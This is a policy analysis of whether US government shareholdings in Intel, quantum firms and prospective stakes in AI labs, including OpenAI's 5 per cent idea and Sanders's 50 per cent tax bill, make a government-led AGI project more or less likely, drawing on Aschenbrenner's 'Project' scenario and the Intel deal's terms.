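# Does State Ownership of Compute Make a Nationalized AGI Project More or Less Likely?

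## What would a nationalized AGI project be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary slightly. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), for example, describes AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. In the United States, private companies are trying to build it. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the leaders on almost every assessment of general capability. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs.

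In a government-led AGI project, the state rather than a company would decide which models to train, who trains them and what they are for. Until recently, this was a topic for AI safety researchers and scenario writers. But since August 2025 the US government has taken shares in chip firms, including Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump talked about part-ownership of the labs for the public. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Shareholdings like these might be a first step towards a government-led project, a substitute for one, or have little to do with it.

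### Compute and the firms that supply it

Training a frontier model takes compute, which means chips, data centres and electric power, and by extension the firms that make and operate them. The supply chain starts with chip design, where Nvidia is far ahead, AMD competes with it, and Google designs chips for its own use. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Samsung and Intel are the other firms with factories near the leading edge. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, fill data centres with the chips and rent them out. The labs come last. Google DeepMind's parent company also designs chips and runs a cloud, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on other firms' data centres.

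Which companies in this chain a government holds shares in probably matters more than how many shares it holds. Shares in Intel give it at most a say in how a chip manufacturer runs its factories, and no vote on what OpenAI trains next. Part of the chain is also outside American jurisdiction, so the US government could take over every American lab and still need a Taiwanese company to make the chips. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national programme might work, AI chips are largely fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and moving that work to the United States would take years.

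The cloud link gives a different kind of power, because a firm that hosts a model can see things that a shareholder in a chip factory cannot. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

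### A ladder of state involvement

Governments involve themselves in industries to different degrees. The lightest form is regulation, where the state sets rules and the company does everything else. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct some production. The state is more involved when it is a customer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Defense Department as one of the few signs of the state drawing closer to the labs.

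State ownership takes several forms. A minority stake, such as the US government's stake in Intel, carries less than half of a company's votes. A golden share lets a government veto certain decisions however much of the company it owns. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A majority owner holds more than half of the shares, as the US Treasury did when it owned about 61 per cent of General Motors after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009.

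Requisition is temporary state control of private property in an emergency, with compensation. During a strike in 1946, President Truman had the Interior Department take over the country's soft-coal mines, and the owners got them back the following year. The form with the most state control is the state-run project, and the usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Nationalization in the strict sense is the transfer of majority ownership or full legal control to the state, so it covers only some of these forms of state control. It includes the government's 2009 takeover of General Motors but not its stake in Intel.

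The order of the rungs is rough because it combines ownership and control, and a government can have either one without much of the other. A golden share can carry more power than a large block of ordinary shares, and Truman's government ran coal mines that it did not own. In March 2009, when Washington was only General Motors' lender, the White House pushed out the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner. By July, the Treasury owned most of the company but had promised to stay out of its daily management.

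The same split appears in proposals for AI. OODA Loop, a technology and security site that opposes the idea, describes a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over the American nuclear programme after the war. The federal government would own the AI infrastructure and private firms would operate it. Depending on the operating contracts, the companies could still make all the important decisions. In a position paper that Lockwood excerpts, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator uses "public AI" to cover layers of the industry that the state owns and operates, as well as utility-style regulation of private firms, though someone could support either without the other.

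Being a customer does not determine who is in control either. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody use them for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the two sides fell out over those limits. The government imposed the restriction on Fable 5 a few months later, although it held no shares that gave it that power and Anthropic still owned the model.

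Whether a nationalized AGI project exists depends on who can start or stop a training run, choose the staff, and decide how the result is used, rather than on who owns the shares. A project could pass this test even if every participating firm had private shareholders. If the state bought a lab but left its managers in charge, the lab would be a nationalized company but not a government-led project. The test also excludes some recent policy that might seem to qualify. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary way for labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. By the time officials get access, the lab has already chosen to build the model and finished training it.

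The forecast depends heavily on how a nationalized project is defined. The Cairo Review's essay concludes that "soft nationalization", a gradual growth of state control through rules, contracts and pressure without a transfer of ownership, is already under way in the United States, while a formal takeover remains an option for a crisis. Under a looser definition that counted soft nationalization as a nationalized project, there would be nothing left to forecast.

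### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Much of the current debate goes back to *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him as a researcher that spring. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

In his sequence, models first improve in jumps until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Along the way, a model demonstrates a frightening capability, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on its own, and someone may also discover Chinese spies inside the labs. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. The labs then merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power,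 and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to start late and then move very fast, with two precedents in mind. In March 2020, American officials went from neglecting Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. The government was slower to pursue the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research after months of waiting, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

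He gave several reasons why the state would not leave the work to companies. He argued that no private firm could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would amount to the most powerful weapon in existence. Competition could also push every lab to race ahead in the months when caution mattered most. He called his main claim descriptive, but in the same chapter he argued just as hard that the project would be the least bad choice.

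He wrote that the project need not involve "literal nationalization". The government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government, rather than a takeover of the Intel or General Motors kind. He conceded in a footnote that this would be extraordinarily private by nuclear standards, since contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. On the ladder, his Project is near the top for control and could be near the bottom for ownership. In his sequence of events, fear drives the government to act, and it never buys shares to gain control. Nothing in his theory therefore implies that a stake in a chip company makes the Project more likely.

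Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credits him with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Something like the frightening demonstration he predicted has also happened. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities.

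US officials and politicians have also adopted this vocabulary. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of the nuclear analogy, Gibbons (2026) traces its use from a congressional commission's 2024 call for "a Manhattan Project-like program" on advanced AI to Energy Secretary Chris Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level.

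The Project has not appeared. When Dubach checked the forecasts against events up to May 2026, he found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to set up such a programme. Export controls on chips, which Aschenbrenner had expected to tighten, had loosened. The largest building plan, Stargate, was a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. In September the White House announced a new executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

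The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a state project. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) created it and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the plan it sets out is more modest. The Energy Department is to build a platform of supercomputers, federal datasets and AI tools, train models for particular scientific fields, and apply them to problems such as fusion and critical materials, subject to the funding Congress provides.

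By its first anniversary in November 2026, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and its first supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It had also secured $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, which include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). So the labs are lending the state their products but still decide what to train. Genesis is state-run, but it is not an AGI project. Its partners' contribution is about half a per cent of what Stargate's backers said they would invest.

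It is too early to call Aschenbrenner wrong. His forecast gives Washington's mood until the end of 2027 to change and the Project until the end of 2028 to emerge, and Dubach calls his own verdict provisional. Still, a fair number of the conditions for the Project were present in 2026, and the government responded with a temporary restriction on one company's model, voluntary early access to new ones and an accord. That response is some evidence for the Cairo Review's forecast that the labs will come to resemble defence contractors, with private owners, classified work and government priority in a crisis. It is weaker evidence about what officials would do after a real catastrophe, which Aschenbrenner's argument relies on.

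### A sign or a push

The question compares the probability of a government-led AGI project (N) by a given year if the state holds stakes in compute firms or labs (S) with the probability by the same year if it does not. The comparison has two readings, which can have different answers.

On the predictive reading, the question is whether an observer who learns that the government has bought shares should raise their estimate of the probability of N. This compares P(N given S) with P(N given no S), and it doesn't matter why S and N are correlated. On the causal reading, the question is whether buying the shares changes the probability of N. This compares a world in which the government buys the shares with one in which it doesn't, but the president, the rivalry with China and the models are the same.

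The readings differ when something else, most obviously alarm about national security, makes both the stakes and the project more likely. To use invented numbers, suppose a government is equally likely to be alarmed or calm. An alarmed government has an 80 per cent chance of buying stakes and a 20 per cent chance of launching a project. For a calm one, the chances are 20 and 2 per cent. Suppose also that the stakes have no effect on the project.

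An observer should then put the chance of a project at 16.4 per cent for a government with stakes and 5.6 per cent for one without. The first estimate is nearly triple the second, even though the stakes have no effect on whether a project happens. Suppose instead that stakes partly substitute for a project, so that buying them cuts the chance of one by a quarter in both kinds of government. The first figure falls to 12.3 per cent, still more than double the second. The purchase then indicates a higher chance of a project while also reducing that chance, so someone who wanted to prevent a project would be mistaken to oppose the purchase because of the correlation.

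How closely the real case resembles this depends on why governments buy shares. Trump's "partnership" was meant to give the public a share in the gains from AI, whereas Aschenbrenner's Project starts from fear of a foreign rival. A government could easily have the first motive without the second, and the more often that happens, the less a share purchase helps predict what comes next.

The causal reading also requires specifying what the government would have done without stakes. A government that bought no shares would still have had contracts, export controls and the Defense Production Act, and might have used them more aggressively. The fair comparison is therefore between a government with these tools and shares and a government with these tools alone. The result may well be different for a stake in a chip manufacturer, which has no say over what anyone trains, than for a stake in a lab.

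## What does the US government own in chipmakers and AI labs?

The US government owns about a tenth of Intel, and in May 2026 it agreed to take smaller stakes in companies working on quantum computing. Stakes in the AI labs were still proposals in early July 2026, ranging from a gift of 5 per cent of the shares to a tax that would give the public half of every large AI company.

### The Intel deal

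The Intel stake grew out of a subsidy. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in the United States, the Biden administration had promised Intel up to $11 billion. Only about $2.2 billion had arrived by March 2025, when the Trump administration froze the rest to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the government would release $8.9 billion and receive 433.3 million new Intel shares. The government had already awarded all of that money. About $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS grants, and the other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply secure chips to the Defense Department. Intel still had to do the Secure Enclave work.

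The announced price of $20.47 a share is an average. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, the government was to get 274.6 million shares for the CHIPS money, at $20.74 each, and 158.7 million for the Secure Enclave money, at $20 each. The second block went into escrow, so the government receives those shares only as it pays Intel. If it never pays some of the money, it still gets half of the shares remaining in escrow for free, and the other half lapse.

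The government also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that manufactures chips for Intel and for outside customers, falls below 51 per cent.

In practice the warrant penalizes a sale of the foundry but doesn't forbid one, and the penalty has grown with Intel's share price. At the closing price of $57.40 on 27 November 2026, a sale would let the government buy $13.8 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

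Intel described the warrant as covering 5 per cent of its stock, which implies a total of 4.81 billion shares after the deal. The government's holding was about 9 per cent of that total. The advertised 9.9 per cent was calculated from the number of shares before the deal. Exercising the full warrant would raise the government's stake to about 13 per cent.

The holding carries little formal power. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. It must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, and against any proposal that the board does not recommend. Apart from cases where the law requires otherwise, it can vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

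- those that would break the agreement
- those that would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government
- those that would seriously impair Intel's ability to keep its side of the deal

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is the loosest, because an administration could argue that many kinds of corporate decisions damage that relationship. But winning that argument would only free it to cast about 9 per cent of the votes, and shareholders don't vote on most decisions about what a chip company makes.

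The government could not sell its Intel shares for a year after the deal closed on 27 August 2025. It can now sell those outside escrow, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks place the stock with many investors, so it cannot sell them all privately to one favoured buyer. Within two weeks of the closing, Intel (2025) registered the shares for possible resale, as the agreement required.

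A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing, lists the grant conditions the government dropped in exchange for the stock. Intel no longer had to reach project milestones before it got paid, share the cash from unusually successful projects, or follow workforce policies beyond those the law requires. It still may not spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad. It also still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries, doing research with certain foreign entities, and selling control of the company to prohibited buyers.

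The milestones had tied public money to the construction of particular factories, which gave the government more direct control than shares it has pledged to vote with the board. So the deal increased the state's ownership of Intel but probably reduced its contractual control over what Intel builds. The stake has done very well as an investment. TechSpot valued it at close to $25 billion in late November 2026.

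### How Intel came to agree

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing over the deal. Justia's public case record, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists the defendants as Intel, its directors, the Commerce Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Call notes and board minutes from the lawsuit became public in November 2026. WIRED reported on them first, and Stan (2026) summarizes them in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*.

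In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on 11 August, and Trump later said he had asked him there for 10 per cent of the company. About a week later, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, made the offer by phone. In a later call, according to Intel's notes, Shapiro warned the chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday.

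Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse. But according to a summary prepared for the directors, he added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The minutes record that the directors found the economic terms unattractive "in their current form", but they approved the deal two days later.

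Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The minutes' phrase "in their current form" fits a board that was still bargaining, and the final agreement sped up the payments and removed conditions. Both accounts could be true, since a company can win concessions on the details of a deal it does not feel free to turn down.

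Justice Department lawyers representing Commerce argue that the CHIPS Act explicitly permits the deal, according to TechSpot. But Intel warned investors in an August 2025 filing that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the transaction unauthorized or void. In May 2026, both sets of defendants asked Judge Richard Andrews of the federal district court in Delaware to dismiss the case, and the hearing is due on 10 December. If the judge rejects the government's reading of the CHIPS Act, other swaps of chip grants for shares could also be open to challenge.

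The government owned no Intel stock when Shapiro made those calls. Its leverage came from frozen grants, a public attack by the president and the chance of winning his favor. It used that leverage to get the shares, so the case is poor evidence that Washington influences chip companies by owning their shares.

### Quantum computing and the appetite for more

The Commerce Department made another such exchange in May 2026, when it agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The stake in GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, is reportedly about 1 per cent.

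Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems that ordinary computers handle badly. They are not used to train today's frontier models. The May deals therefore extended the practice to new companies without bringing the government any closer to the compute that the labs use.

In an interview that Fortune published about nine months after the Intel deal, Trump said he had asked Tan for a tenth of the company for free, got an immediate yes, and regretted not asking for more, according to a news story reposted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum. Intel's shares had risen more than 300 per cent by then. Trump regretted the price he got, as an investor who had missed a bargain would, so his regret is weak evidence that he wanted to run Intel.

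### Proposals for the labs

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed to reporters aboard Air Force One that his administration was also considering stakes in leading AI companies. He described "concepts" in which the companies would give pieces of themselves to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year, according to a CNBC report that Deutscher cites. Under this idea, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment vehicle, and households might receive a dividend.

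This resembles the Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI had proposed in a policy paper that April. The fund would invest in companies that build frontier models and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. Officials had not settled what to do with any shares they received. Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the equity to go into Trump Accounts, the government-seeded investment accounts for children. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, attributes this account of the disagreement to Semafor. Both plans are ways of handing out money, and neither requires the government to vote on anything a lab does.

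At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI had reason to suggest this, because a 5 per cent gift would cost its shareholders far less than the 50 per cent that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. Altman had met Sanders in June and told him that he agreed with public equity in AI companies but could not support a stake that large. OpenAI would also lose no ground to its rivals if every large lab gave up the same fraction.

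By early July there was no sign that Anthropic had offered the government its own shares. A source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic does support spreading the gains from AI, and its public position on this was fairly close to OpenAI's. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government could fund income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts. According to the Sanders bill, Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund too.

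### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would impose a tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, points out that a company would have to pay by issuing new shares, rather than using existing ones, until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, which would halve each existing shareholder's stake.

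The government's half would include half of each class of stock, so the Treasury would also receive the shares with extra votes that founders of some technology companies use to keep control. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

A company would owe the tax if its AI businesses took in more than $200 million in a year. Under the bill, those businesses include the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, large AI data centres, advanced robotics, and the semiconductors that go into AI data centres. That would cover Nvidia and the big cloud companies as well as the labs. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and only that part would owe the tax. The bill's provisions on foreign companies mostly concern American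 firms that move abroad, and it is difficult to see how Washington would make TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, hand over half its stock.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would name as many directors at each company as its shares allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and the bill would protect them from legal challenge when these goals conflict with the company's profits.

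An owner with exactly half of the votes can block any proposal that needs a majority, but can't pass one if all the other owners oppose it. Sanders mostly talks about blocking. He told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

The bill could still produce majority ownership in two ways. A company that handed over too little stock would owe a penalty large enough to raise the government's stake to at least 60 per cent. And because the fund could not sell its shares, a company that bought back stock from its other owners would raise the fund's stake above half. Either outcome would nationalize the company in the strict sense, but the penalty is meant to make companies hand over the stock they owe, and a company could avoid the second outcome by not buying back shares.

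Even then, the bill would poorly suit a government that wanted an AGI project. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies, so it could not direct the labs to merge or divide up the research, as they do in Aschenbrenner's scenario. It would also have to publish its votes every quarter, which would conflict with running a secret programme. Its directors would, however, be present when each lab decided what to train, and the bill would give the state more influence over that decision than any of the other proposals.

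The payouts would also be much larger than under OpenAI's offer. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund a year would give every American more than $1,000. If the same companies gave 5 per cent of their stock instead of half, the same payout rate would give each American about $100. Both sums assume that the companies have profits to distribute, and Sanders acknowledged that many of them do not yet. Roll Call and Munis judged the bill unlikely to become law, and it had no cosponsors when he introduced it.

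| Company | Size of stake | Instrument | Voting rights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% as announced, about 9% after the new shares | Common stock, part of it in escrow | Must follow the board, with exceptions | Deal closed August 2025 |
| Intel | 240.5 million further shares | Five-year warrant at $20 a share | None until the government buys the shares | Usable only if Intel's share of its foundry falls below 51% |
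| GlobalFoundries | About 1% | Shares in exchange for a grant | None reported | Agreed May 2026 |
| IBM and seven other quantum-computing companies | None reported | Shares in exchange for grants | None reported | Agreed May 2026 |
| OpenAI and other leading AI companies | 5% | Donated shares | None reported | Idea floated by July 2026 |
| Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50% | New shares paid as a tax | Full, through a commission | Bill introduced June 2026 |

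### What the shares let the government do

The government can profit from a rise in Intel's share price, make a sale of the foundry expensive, and vote freely if someone tries to undo the agreement. Its shares do not let it choose the chief executive, set production plans or see what each customer has ordered.

The government's Intel shares also give it no say over the chips that most frontier models depend on. Nvidia designs most of those chips and TSMC manufactures them. Owning Intel stock gives the government no right to decide how many chips TSMC makes, whom Nvidia sells them to, or which lab gets them first.

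The stake could matter more if Intel began to make a large share of frontier AI chips, because the government would then own part of a company that the labs could not easily do without. The government already has a financial reason to steer orders to Intel, and Shapiro's remark about customers suggests that officials had thought of doing so. But more orders would not change the voting agreement, so any real power over production would have to come from elsewhere, such as government contracts or the Defense Production Act. Intel also warns investors in its filing about the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company.

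In November 2026, President Trump got the chief executive he wanted at Nvidia without a shareholder vote. The board had refused to take back Jensen Huang, who had left the post over a personal scandal with national security implications, and Trump publicly called for his return. The board reversed itself on 23 November, and Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump had dialled into the board meeting to argue for Huang.

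Trump had good reason to exaggerate his part, and the directors may have had commercial motives, since Nvidia's shares jumped more than 30 per cent that day. Nvidia confirmed only that its board relied on input from senior officials in concluding that Huang posed no security risk. Still, the president seems to have helped decide who runs the most important company in AI hardware. The government owns about a tenth of Intel's stock, but its agreement with the company requires it to vote for the board's nominees for director.

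## How could a minority stake raise or lower the odds of a takeover?

A minority stake can change how much a government wants the rest of a company and how hard it would be to get. A takeover here means the state nationalizes a lab by acquiring every share it does not already own. No other owner could then stop officials from starting a government-led AGI project, though the takeover would not by itself create one.

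Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a stake could either raise or lower the odds of a takeover. In Kalash's account, nationalization usually begins with measures such as equity stakes and subsidies, but a stake of 1 to 5 per cent could also serve as "political insurance" for an AI company. These claims are compatible, because most takeovers could begin with a stake even if most stakes never lead to a takeover.

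### What a shareholder can find out

Officials are unlikely to seize a model they don't know about. If the state had directors on a lab's board, they would learn early about new capabilities and security failures, which might lead the government to value control more highly. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a frightening demonstration has that effect, and a director might see one months before the public.

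How much the state learns from a stake depends on its terms. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Intel holding as passive. Kalash wants any stake in a lab to be passive too, with capped or suspended votes and preferably no board seats. Senator Sanders's 50 per cent plan, by contrast, would put government directors on the board. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) ask whether a stake could give agencies a new way to access users' data, but they don't identify a proposal that would allow it.

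Better information could also make officials less keen to take over the lab. A director might find that the lab guards its model weights well, or that its next model is disappointing.

### A routine for buying shares

Intel announced its deal with the government 11 days after Trump met the company's chief executive. Later deals should be even easier, because officials now have contracts to copy and lawyers who have done it before. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a count of about 30 announced deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion and spread over several agencies. Their guest Jonathan Hillman, whose team keeps the count, said the Pentagon alone was evaluating hundreds more. He also thought officials were paying very little attention to how they would sell the shares, which makes it more likely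 that the government will still own them when a crisis comes.

Still, officials learn from these deals how to buy a small part of a company, not how to run an AI lab.

Congress has begun to write rules for government equity stakes, and the drafts would make a large stake in a lab harder to get. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee voted 41–0 in April to send the full House a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act and limit equity investments under it. Legis1 reports that the bill would bar the government from ending up with 15 per cent or more of a company's shares. That would rule out a repeat of the Pentagon's 15 per cent stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner.

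*DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026) reports that the company would also have to be unable to raise more equity privately on commercially reasonable terms, and that the government would have to sell its stake as soon as commercially feasible. A frontier lab would struggle to meet the first condition. Mallaby thinks OpenAI raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round, but that is still about $40 billion of private money.

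A Senate defence bill is narrower still. It would give a Pentagon lending office an equity investment account with $250 million in its first year, which the office could spend only on critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) adds that the Senate panel wants an oversight board and regular briefings.

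If bills like these became law, Congress would both approve small government shareholdings and cap them. But the House limits cover only investments under the Defense Production Act, and the Intel shares came from CHIPS Act money. The administration has also turned agency loans into shares, as the American Action Forum points out, so a president who wanted a stake in a lab might find another legal basis.

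### Precedent and Thierer's shared premise

Critics on the free-market right worry most about precedent. DeHaven argues in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that once Washington demands shares in private firms, "the principle has already been conceded" and the parties are only fighting over who uses the power. Republicans who accepted the Intel deal would find it awkward to call Sanders's plan socialism. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes that plan as a "supercharged" version of what Trump's officials were already discussing.

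The history DeHaven recounts weakens the argument somewhat. In 2022, before the Intel deal, Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren tried unsuccessfully to amend the CHIPS Act to make subsidized companies give the government warrants, shares or senior debt. So Sanders did not get the idea from Trump, but Trump's deals probably made it harder for Republicans to object.

Intel's directors agreed to their deal, however reluctantly, while the Sanders plan would force companies to hand over half their stock. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a legal commentary by Ilya Somin, argues that this would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and a court would have to decide whether that label makes a legal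 difference. Negotiated deals like Intel's would not help him much in court.

In an essay for R Street, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer divides nationalization into a "hard" form, outright government ownership, and a "soft" form, which covers equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. He argues that both share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation. Anyone who accepts a stake on that ground has therefore accepted the main reason for a takeover. He also expects the stake itself to do harm, because once the government owns part of a company, officials start to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support.

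Thierer is right that many people who want stakes distrust markets, and a government that distrusts markets is probably more likely to nationalize a lab. But this mostly supports the claim that a stake predicts a takeover, not that it causes one. If distrust causes both, refusing the stake won't remove the distrust. Some people also want a stake for other reasons. Someone who expects private labs to become hugely profitable, and wants households to get some of the money, is relying on markets to work.

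A minority stake can set a precedent that makes a takeover easier, but it can also give opponents time to organize. The debate over stakes has already alerted people who would fight a takeover. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI czar, came out against government shareholdings the same day that Trump spoke warmly of them, and warned about nationalization.

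### Dividends

If an AI fund paid money to households, voters would notice when the payments fell. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that presidents would press the companies to deliver at least the promised dividend, especially before elections. If a small stake did not produce enough to keep that promise, the government might then ask for a larger stake.

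Small stakes would pay fairly little. Mallaby estimated that 5 per cent of the 12 biggest American AI companies, generously defined to include Apple, would provide a one-time payment of just under $20,000 to each citizen under 18. Alaska's oil fund, which people often cite as a model, took six years to make its first payment.

Dividends are a reason to want more shares but a poor reason to want an AGI project, because they depend on the labs' sales, and a secret programme that kept its best models for the state would have much less to sell. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expect a government with shares to behave like any other investor and favour whatever raises the value of its shares, including looser regulation. Such a government would be reluctant to take a profitable lab out of commercial business.

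### Rescuing a failing lab

The state might also end up owning a lab because the lab ran out of money. R Street argues that lenders would expect the government to protect its investment, even though Senator Sanders promises that his fund would not bail anyone out. Lenders would then watch the company less closely and its managers could take bigger risks, so the state's shares would make both a failure and a rescue more likely. R Street cites the government-sponsored enterprises, federally chartered lenders that Washington has repeatedly helped even though their bonds carry a notice that the government does not guarantee them.

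Mallaby suspects that Altman wants a backstop. He thinks OpenAI is short of money, and that investors would take a government shareholding as a sign that Washington will steer contracts to the company. He cites press reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned technology executives after the Intel deal and asked them to consider Intel for their chips. Patterson found this reading surprising because OpenAI seemed to her to have plenty of access to capital.

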